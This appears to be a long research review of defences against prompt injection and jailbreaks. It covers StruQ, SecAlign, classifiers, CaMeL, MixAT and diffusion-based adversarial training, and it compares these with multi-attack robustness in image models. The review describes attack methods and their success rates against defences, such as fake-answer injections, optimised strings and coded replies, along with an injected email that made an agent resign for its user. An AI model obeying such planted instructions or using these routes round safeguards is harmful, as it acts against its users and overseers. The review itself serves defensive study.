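Prompt injection belongs to an old family of security flaws. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle of the right pitch. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Programmers prevent SQL injection in a similar way, by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models.

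StruQ has two parts. The first is an ordinary program that takes the developer's instruction and the outside data as separate inputs and joins them with markers made from reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The second part is a model trained to follow only the developer's instruction. Half of its training examples are ordinary. A quarter have an instruction from another example at the end of the data, and the last quarter have a fake answer there followed by a new instruction, as though the first task were finished. In every case, the model is trained to answer the developer's instruction.

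StruQ worked almost perfectly against handwritten injections. The fake-answer attack succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended Llama-7B and never on the StruQ version, which was just as useful. Automated attacks still got through the StruQ version: one that uses a second language model to search for effective wordings succeeded 9% of the time, and GCG succeeded 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training injections were too generic, since the automated attacks tailored each injection to the model's task.

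### Training a preference against the planted instruction

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the remaining weakness to StruQ's loss, which only makes the right answer more likely. A model can produce so many different replies that raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of another. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss also takes the wrong answer into account:

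$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an input that contains an injection, $y_w$ is the answer to the real instruction and $y_l$ is the answer to the planted one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. $g(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of a reply $y$ due to training. At the start the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the wrong answer ten trillion times less likely while keeping the right answer's probability the same lowers the loss to about 0.05. A change that large is realistic for a whole reply because its probability is a product over many tokens.

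Nobody has to label the examples. Suppose the real instruction is to summarise a book review, and the researchers plant a question about the capital of France in the review. The right answer is the summary, and the wrong one is "Paris", which is already in the dataset as the correct answer to the planted question.

The table shows the highest success rate among three automated attacks, none of which the researchers used in training.

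| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

So a defence built for one kind of attack can generalise widely within that kind. But SecAlign's usefulness was tested only on single instructions, and it did much worse when the same group tried it on agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. The share of tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, where tasks require tools such as email and files, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

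Much of the damage arose because SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, which taught the model to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, the user's request often comes last, after a long system message, so the model ignored it and returned an empty reply. The researchers moved about half of the injections to the start of the data. They also replaced the training answers, which came from an old OpenAI model, with answers the model itself had written before the training. With only one of these changes, the model completed 15.5% of the tasks. With both, it completed 84.5%.

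That is higher than the undefended model's score, but only this model improved, and three others lost one to two percentage points on the same test. Injections on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The training data contained no agent tasks, so the protection carried over to a new setting. The SecAlign model's rate was 0%, but it returned empty replies, which also count as resisting an attack. The newly defended model also got better at treating instructions as text. When asked to reword a command without carrying it out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

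### What this design leaves out

None of these three methods protects against jailbreaks. If a customer asks the bookshop assistant for the murderer's name, the request arrives through the trusted channel, and this training doesn't teach the model to refuse it. The methods also don't stop someone from extracting private text from the training data.

Defences like SecAlign need the surrounding software to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. A developer can build this into a program that summarises reviews, but someone chatting with an assistant may paste in an email, add comments, and is unlikely to mark which parts are instructions. Chen and colleagues did not test injections spread over several messages, and their training covers only text, although a web agent may also look at images. Even against prompt injection, the protection is incomplete, since GCG strings optimised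 against the finished 70B model succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues expect that applications will need to combine SecAlign with detectors and limits on the surrounding system.

### Finding attacks and repairing the model

If no defence is complete, a developer can still try to find the gaps before attackers do. OpenAI described such a process for its Atlas web browser in December 2025. Atlas has an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so a prompt injection in an email or on a website could lead it to send money or delete files.

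OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker revises the draft several times before finalising it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work and ships the new version to users. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can feed in attacks it sees outsiders using. GPT-Red is a later attacker of the same kind.

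One of the attacks it found was an email that instructed the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent after finding a new class of such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The announcement explains the process but doesn't give success rates from before and after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much safer the browser became.

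OpenAI does not expect to eliminate prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people and describes as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, doubts that this is enough. Eriksen told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that searching for attacks catches obvious failures, but that the risk will remain until agents have much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

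### How far a repair generalises

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a developer can learn from a single successful attack. They doubted that defences a developer builds once and never updates would hold up, noting that attackers had broken even circuit breakers within hours of their release.

One study gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, harmful requests nested inside another task, and conversations that escalate over many turns. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The best of the five defences tested used these imitations to retrain an input classifier, a separate model that blocks suspicious prompts, and left the chat model unchanged.

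On average across three chat models, the repair cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants the defender had not seen. The cipher examples, for instance, used a shifted alphabet or number codes, while the variant used Morse code. The imitations lowered the average success rate over both sets from 12%, with only the original examples, to about 1.3%. Filters that searched for telltale text patterns worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on variants. With the best method, the models refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

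These repairs therefore covered more than the exact attack that prompted them. But each variant belonged to a strategy the defender had already seen, so the study does not show whether a repair against ciphers helps against escalating conversations. The method also depends on the developer recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues add that quick repair suits misuse that takes many exchanges to cause harm, but comes too late if one answer can do serious damage.

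### Layers outside the model

Companies already combine safety training with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists training alongside monitors, isolated environments for running code, and asking the user to confirm a purchase. OpenAI values the monitors partly because it can update them quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar plan at Google DeepMind, with monitoring and restricted access backing up training.

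Anthropic's classifiers have the most published testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written description of what is harmful and acceptable. To cover a new danger, the company can change the description and generate new examples.

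Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get round that system in two ways. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. Such tricks also left the attacker with a less capable model. On a hard science test, two of them lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. To save computing, they first check all traffic with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the chat model's own activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

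Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. The older system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about one time in nine, so the improvement in robustness is likely but not certain. The reduction in computing is clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% of the older one's extra computing. It also refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Continuous adversarial training, by contrast, made every model that Fu and Wang tested less helpful. But the classifiers in these tests cover only one group of subjects, while a model's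 training has to cover all of them.

System designs can instead limit what an injection can make an agent do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2026), by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes one such system, CaMeL. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, before anything reads the outside data. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the data, and ordinary software checks each action against a set of rules. In the bookshop example, a line planted in a review could not add an email to the plan. It could still distort the summary of that review, a problem that training such as SecAlign addresses and CaMeL does not.

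In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) propose a single detector that needs no training and is designed to detect several kinds of attack. They argue that prompt injections, backdoors and small hostile changes to a text all depend on a few words in the prompt, called a trigger. UniGuardian makes many copies of the prompt, hides a few words in each, and measures how much this changes the model's predictions for its own reply. If hiding one group of words has an unusually large effect, those words may be a trigger. By default, UniGuardian makes 200 copies of a 100-word prompt and hides about four words in each.

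The researchers score the detector by how often it rates an attacked prompt as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detector scored 0.94 to nearly 1 on backdoors, 0.75 to 0.90 on injections and jailbreaks, and 0.75 to 0.81 on hostile changes. Lin and colleagues report that it beat every other detector on injections, but their results include cases where SmoothLLM, an existing method, did better. The hostile changes were very simple, such as adding a sad hashtag to a cheerful film review to mislead a model that sorts reviews by mood. The detector covers both input attacks and backdoors, which few trained defences are designed to do. It is weaker when an attacker rewrites the whole prompt, because the attack then doesn't depend on a small group of words.

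### Shared weaknesses and late repairs

Supporters of a general trained defence can reply that layers help only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose safety training and a classifier each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they fail on the same attacks, 10% get through and the classifier adds nothing. Some overlap is likely because many classifiers, like the model they protect, are language models fine-tuned on examples. A request in a form that neither set of examples includes may get past both.

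Cunningham and colleagues found that two of their classifiers, both fine-tuned language models, gave jailbreak attempts similar scores, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe's scores differed more from the larger classifier's, and combining those two worked much better, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. These results suggest that layers share weaknesses, but that a developer can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that work in different ways. Rules enforced by ordinary software, as in CaMeL, should share the fewest weaknesses with defences trained into the model.

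The other objection is that a developer who repairs one attack at a time is always behind the attackers. OpenAI tries to get ahead by searching for attacks itself, with computing power and access to the agent's reasoning that outsiders lack. Whether this works depends on how much each repair covers. A repair that stops a whole class of attacks should make new ones rarer and harder to find, but if it stops only one version, the attacker can switch to another. The results of Peng and colleagues fall between these cases, since their repairs covered new variants of a strategy but the study did not test new strategies.

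Repairs and outer layers also work only when a company runs the model. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers and keep using the unrepaired version, so any protection has to come from the weights.

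## Whether robustness to one attack carries over to others

Peng and colleagues found that a fix for one jailbreak strategy also stops close variants of it. A general defence must also protect against different kinds of attack. Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker changes a picture of a cat so slightly that a person still sees a cat, but the classifier labels it a lorry.

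### Why defences against two attacks can conflict

Researchers sort these attacks by how they limit the change to a picture. An $\ell_\infty$ attack may change every pixel, but each by only a tiny amount. An $\ell_1$ attack limits the total change across all pixels, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. An $\ell_2$ attack limits the straight-line distance between the old picture and the new one. Other attacks rotate or shift the whole picture.

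Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can withstand several of these attacks, and proved that in one simple setting it cannot. Each example in that setting has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and the classifier has to work out the label from $d+1$ clues:

$$x_0 = y \ \text{ with probability } p_0 \ (\text{otherwise } -y), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

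The clue $x_0$ is strong, while the others are weak because each is random noise whose average is shifted towards the right label by only $\eta$. If $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, then $\eta = 0.02$, and a single weak clue is almost useless. But the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 when the label is +1 and −200 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label about 98% of the time.

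An $\ell_\infty$ attack that moves every clue by 0.04 can change the total from 200 to −200 but barely changes the strong clue. An $\ell_1$ attack with a budget of 2 can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but it shifts the total by 2 at most. If the strong clue is +1 and the weak clues lean towards −1, the example could be a +1 example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a −1 example after the $\ell_1$ attack. No classifier can distinguish these cases, so any label it gives will be wrong in one of them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove nearly the same result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations.

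The paper also tests real pictures, which need not behave this way. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a model trained only against an $\ell_\infty$ attack classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under that attack, and a model trained only against an $\ell_1$ attack classified 66.2% correctly under that one. A third model trained on whichever attack did more damage to each picture. When the attacker could choose either attack, it got 61.1% right, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached if the two defences did not conflict. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone did much worse, with 16.4% right against the same attacker.

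On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained on three attacks at once was only about 50% accurate under attack. This was partly because of gradient masking. Training had flattened the loss around many images, so gradient-based searches found no attack there, although other kinds of search did.

Tramèr and Boneh also tested mixtures of attacks, such as half the permitted pixel noise combined with half the permitted rotation. This lowered the accuracy of models trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits. A model trained on every attack in a set may therefore still be weak against a mixture of them.

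### Better searches and unseen attacks

Some of the conflict came from the way researchers searched for attacks during training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, noted that earlier methods ran a separate search for each kind of attack. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single search. At each step it finds the best move under each limit and takes the one that raises the loss most. The table gives the share of CIFAR10 pictures that each model classified correctly, so here higher is better. The limits differ from those of Tramèr and Boneh.

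| Training | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | $\ell_2$ attacks | $\ell_1$ attacks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Separate searches, worst result | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Separate searches, all results | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

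Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks protected well against $\ell_2$ attacks but poorly against $\ell_1$ attacks. The model trained on $\ell_1$ attacks was weak even against other attacks within the same limit. But the single search produced a model that nearly matched the $\ell_\infty$ specialist and beat the $\ell_2$ specialist, so defences against these three attacks conflict much less than the earlier results suggested.

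All three attacks in that table were part of the training. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested what happens with attacks that were not. They took 16 defended CIFAR10 models and attacked them in nine ways, including colour changes and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. To make easy and hard attacks comparable, they divided a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist trained on that very attack. For a model $h$ and a set of attacks $K$, the worst-case score is

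$$100 \times \min_{P \in K} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the specialist's accuracy under attack $P$. The average score replaces the minimum with a mean. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. If the specialist gets 60% of pictures right under some attack, a score of 3.30 means that the general model gets 2% right. Random guessing among ten categories would get 10%, and every one of the 16 models did worse than that under its worst attack.

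This is a severe test, because the 180 attacks include very strong ones and no model had trained on more than a small share of them. But the score is based on the single attack that works best across all the pictures, and an attacker who could choose a different attack for each picture would do at least as well. Dai and colleagues also found that the usual remedies did not improve the worst case. Extra training data raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. In one set of experiments, longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the models became weaker against elastic distortions.

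Protecting image models against many kinds of attack remains an open problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, ranks worst-case protection against multiple attacks as the most important gap in the field. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes training on pixel-noise attacks and 18 transformations of other kinds. Giving the noise attacks more weight and the others less made the model more robust to noise but hardly changed its overall accuracy under attack.

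### What changes with language models

The theorem about conflicting attacks applies poorly to jailbreaks because it depends on the attacker disguising examples of both labels. People disguise harmful requests as harmless ones but rarely have a reason to do the opposite. Suppose that +1 in the simple setting means "harmful" and that attackers alter only harmful requests. A model could then refuse whenever either the strong clue or the total of the weak clues indicates harm. It would usually withstand either attack alone, because each attack removes only one of these signs. It would fail if an attacker combined the two, and it would refuse more harmless requests, since either sign can be wrong by chance. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that protection against one jailbreak must weaken protection against another.

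Only experiments can show whether training on one jailbreak helps against another. *MixAT* has the most useful comparison because it tests models trained on different attacks, all versions of Zephyr-7B, against the same list of attacks. PAP, the first attack in the table, rewords a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The union covers seven ways of asking, three of which are not in the table.

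| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Handwritten jailbreaks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 (GCG strings) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT (continuous perturbations) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| PAP rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
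| MixAT with GCG strings | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2, which trains on optimised strings, stopped them completely, but persuasive rewording still worked on 65% of requests. Training on rewording cut its success rate to 2.5%, but optimised strings still worked on 55% of requests. Each kind of training helped a little against the other attack, since both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on the undefended model. But an attacker who could use all seven methods succeeded on 77.5% of requests against either defence.

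R2D2's apparent transfer to PAIR, which also rewords requests and which R2D2 never trained on, depended on the requests tested. PAIR's success rate was low on the first set, but it succeeded against the same model on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from another test set. Chance also affects these figures. When the researchers ran PAIR three times against one CAT model, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the same 40 requests. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, though the gap between 0% and 65% is far too large to be chance.

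### How MixAT combines two kinds of training

Training on reworded text covers inputs that people might really type, but only a limited number of them. Continuous perturbations are quick to search, but they stay close to the original request. MixAT applies the perturbation to a request that has already been reworded. In symbols, the set of altered inputs is

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

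where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the rewordings of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is the continuous perturbation. For the bookshop assistant, the developer might take a plea from a customer who claims to have finished the novel already, and then search for the most damaging small change to the numbers behind that plea. By default, half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use plain ones, and the program adds a perturbation in both cases.

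DualAT is a simpler variant that uses the same two ingredients separately, so each batch contains either rewordings or perturbed plain requests. Its union success rate was 22.5%, compared with 15% for MixAT. The difference is only three requests out of 40, but a further experiment supports it. The researchers tested nine shares of batches with rewordings, from 10% to 90%, and MixAT had the lower union rate at eight of them. Its rates ranged from 5% to 22.5%, and DualAT's from 15% to 72.5%. Evidently, the starting point of the perturbations matters as well as the content of the training data.

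MixAT is also good evidence of transfer. The model trained on no examples of PAIR or of two other automated attacks, TAP and AutoDAN, and all three failed on every request in the main test. It did less well against GCG, which accounts for most of the union rate. Adding some GCG strings to the training data halved the union rate to 7.5%, but training took about eight times as long.

The 15% is a rough figure because it represents only six requests out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. *MixAT* reports 15% in its main table but 12.5% in its text, and three repeated rounds of attacks gave results from 12.5% to 17.5%. Part of the protection came from generating the attacks against the model as it changed during training. When the researchers prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the union rate rose to 25%.

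In its abstract, *MixAT* reports a union rate below 20% for its method and above 50% for earlier defences, but neither figure holds for Llama3-8B. MixAT's rate on that model was 25%, and it reached 15% only with GCG strings added. A publicly released version of the model trained with an earlier defence, latent adversarial training, had a rate of 40%. On Mistral-7B, MixAT's rate was 52.5%. The abstract's claim holds for Zephyr-7B, for Llama3.1-8B at 12.5%, and for two larger Qwen models at 15% and 7.5%.

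On Llama3-8B, robustness did not fully carry over to GCG, which succeeded on 22.5% of requests. The other six ways of asking together broke only one further request. CAT, which does not train on rewordings, held GCG to 7.5% on the same model. Adding rewordings may therefore have weakened the protection against optimised strings, but the CAT model also trained for more than twice as many steps, which could explain the difference.

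Two studies from 2026 report broader transfer. *CHASE* (2026) describes training a model against an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning and starts without templates. The trained model resisted other attacks better than one trained on fixed templates. The paper's explanation is that the attacker rediscovers a few framings, such as fiction and role-play, that most published jailbreaks also use. If so, the transfer depends on these shared framings, and an attack without them might still work. The trained model also refused too many harmless requests involving stories and games.

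*AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. Attention heads are the parts of the model that relate the words of a text to one another. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. When handwritten jailbreaks and GCG strings were added to the training, it rejected 96.58%, so adding them seems to have made almost no difference. But these figures are averages over attacks, so they do not show for how many requests at least one attack would succeed.

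### Gaps in the data and errors in the search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why adversarial training has transferred so unevenly, and propose a remedy. Ideally, a developer would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over all the text that people might write:

$$\mathcal{R}_{pop}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

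Here $q$ is the true distribution of prompts $x$ and replies $y$, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In practice, the search may miss the worst $\delta$ around a given prompt, and the developer has only a limited list of prompts, which may leave out whole regions of $q$. Hu and colleagues argue that methods such as CAT have worked on the search but neglected the list of prompts. If every training example asks the bookshop assistant outright for the ending, even a perfect search around those examples may never come near a question about how readers used to explain the ending. This would explain why past-tense requests succeed against models that resist elaborate optimised strings.

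Hu and colleagues fill the gaps with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily continue a prompt but cannot easily infer a prompt from a reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so when given a harmful reply, it can propose many different prompts that could plausibly have come before it.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests and had the diffusion model LLaDA-8B write 1,000 prompts for the reply to each. They kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to defend, which gave 1,600 training prompts. They then applied continuous adversarial training to these. The full objective of distributional adversarial training, or DAT, is

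$$\mathcal{L}_{DAT} = \mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\mathcal{D}_{harm},\; x\sim p^{diff}(x\mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{ref}\mid x+\delta)\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

$\mathcal{D}_{harm}$ is the set of harmful replies, $p^{diff}$ is the diffusion model and $y_{ref}$ is a refusal. The part in round brackets combines CAT's away and toward losses. The last term penalises the model for answering ordinary requests differently than before. The outer average addresses gaps in the data, and the inner maximum handles the search.

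### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far this substitute objective can be from the ideal one. Let $\mathcal{R}_{diff}$ be the worst-case loss averaged over the diffusion model's prompts instead of real ones, with both averages taken over harmful replies only. Then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{pop}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{diff}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones. For a given reply, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true distribution and the diffusion model assign to the same set of prompts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound assumes that this distance, averaged over harmful replies, is at most $\varepsilon$.

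If a quantity lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between those distributions. The result follows by applying this bound to the loss for each reply and then averaging over the replies. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the bound is 9, which is of little use because two numbers between −5 and 5 can never differ by more than 10.

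Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$. Doing so would require the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful replies, which nobody has. Long texts can vary in so many ways that a diffusion model might write very natural prompts and still be at a distance close to 1 from that distribution. The assumption of a bounded loss is easier to meet, because a developer can cap the loss. But Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that CAT had placed on its losses, because the model became more robust without them.

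Another difference is that the theorem averages over all of the diffusion model's prompts, whereas the training uses only the 16 most effective out of every 1,000. Both risks in the bound are also averages over prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random from everything people write. The bound supports the idea that a better generator brings training closer to real language, but it doesn't quantify how safe the resulting model is.

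### One added attack

Hu and colleagues tested several defences on 100 harmful requests with five attacks. One attack sent each plain request 1,000 times, and another, called best-of-N, sent 1,000 randomly garbled versions of it. The last, inpainting, used prompts from a diffusion model. *MixAT* could not have included inpainting, because *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduced it about six months later. The MixAT models here are the stronger version, with GCG strings. The average column is the unweighted mean of the five rates.

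| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 59.8% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 21.0% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 23.8% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 34.6% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 17.4% | 77% |
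| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 10.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none added | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 72.2% | 100% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 25.2% | 93% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 16.4% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 4.4% | 18% |

MixAT protected Llama3-8B well against four attacks but left a serious weakness that only a fifth, inpainting, revealed. The first four succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, so together they could have broken at most 10% of requests. Adding inpainting raised the combined figure to 77%. The large number of attempts does not explain the increase, because 1,000 tries with the plain request succeeded only 1% of the time.

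The averages show little of this. Even with inpainting included, MixAT's average on Llama3-8B was only 17.4%. The average and the union rate can also rank defences differently. CAT had a much lower average than circuit breakers, but their union rates were only six points apart.

DAT had by far the lowest union rate on both models, though it was still 36% on Llama3-8B, compared with 18% on the other model. Against the four other attacks, DAT was slightly worse than MixAT, averaging 4.5%. It was about as helpful as the other adversarially trained models, but all of them refused more harmless requests than the original Llama3-8B.

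### Which part of the method does the work

Hu and colleagues tested the two halves of their explanation by removing the continuous perturbations and training Llama3-8B on the diffusion prompts alone. Inpainting then succeeded on only 23% of requests, but best-of-N succeeded on 88%, and the union was also 88%. CAT, which uses the perturbations without the diffusion prompts, had the same union rate, with 0% for best-of-N and 88% for inpainting. Each half of the method protected against the attack that the other missed, and only combining them lowered the union rate to 36%. This closely matches the division into gaps in the data and errors in the search, and resembles the earlier results for R2D2 and for training on rewording, where two narrow defences had the same high union rate for opposite reasons.

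Another experiment compared the 16 most effective prompts for each request with the 16 least effective of the 1,000. The researchers adjusted the two models to be equally helpful. The model trained on the most effective prompts withstood inpainting on 78% of requests, and the other on 39%. Even a single effective prompt per request gave 46%. The sheer amount of data therefore cannot explain the gain. More effective prompts did help, since going from one to 16 per request cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. (The main experiment's rate of 32% comes from a differently tuned model.)

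Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must be natural ones, which would lead to harmful replies from many models. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they chose prompts that worked well on the model being trained. Natural prompts may be better, or a model may simply learn little from attacks that fail. Their evidence on naturalness comes from a separate test, in which inpainting prompts written for Llama3-8B also worked on five other models much more often than GCG strings did.

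### Whether the next attack would break it

DAT was trained on prompts generated by the same method as the inpainting attack, so inpainting is not a held-out attack for it. Three of the researchers who developed DAT had also worked on the attack. The harmful requests used in training and testing came from different collections, so DAT had to generalise to new requests, but not to a new way of writing prompts. MixAT had not trained on inpainting, so the gap between 77% and 36% partly reflects this difference in training.

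The four attacks other than inpainting are a fairer test of transfer, and the results on them are mixed. On Llama3-8B, DAT and CAT averaged almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.3%, with DAT doing better against PAIR and worse against GCG. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT averaged 2% and CAT 8.5%, which suggests that the diffusion prompts helped against other kinds of attack. But the DAT model had also trained with twice as many search steps, which may explain part of the difference.

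There is reason to expect DAT to hold up better than its predecessors. Its diffusion prompts are more varied than GCG strings or garbled requests, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, and a defence that covers a wide range of natural prompts should leave fewer easy ways to attack the model. But CAT and MixAT also looked strong until someone tried an attack outside their training. The same could happen to DAT with prompts from a different generator, or with requests spread over several messages. A good first test would be past-tense and translated requests, because Hu and colleagues use failures on both to motivate their method but include neither in their experiments.

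## Whether trained defences hold against attackers who adapt

Someone with a real goal looks deliberately for attacks that a defence's training has missed, and keeps looking after the first failure.

Suppose the bookshop retrains its assistant after a customer got the ending by asking it to play a gossiping librarian. If the developer tests the new version with the same request, the assistant will refuse. That is a static attack, a fixed prompt reused without regard to the defence. A customer who has heard about the retraining will try something else, perhaps a school quiz on the final chapter. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence, and it is the better test because a defence $D$ is only as good as its result against the best attack available:

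$$V(D) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}_a(D)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that the threat model allows, and $\mathrm{ASR}_a(D)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against the defence. No one can compute this maximum, but testing any single attack gives a lower bound. The bound may be very loose if the attack is known for working on older models. Security engineers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a design that depends on secrecy fails once its details leak.

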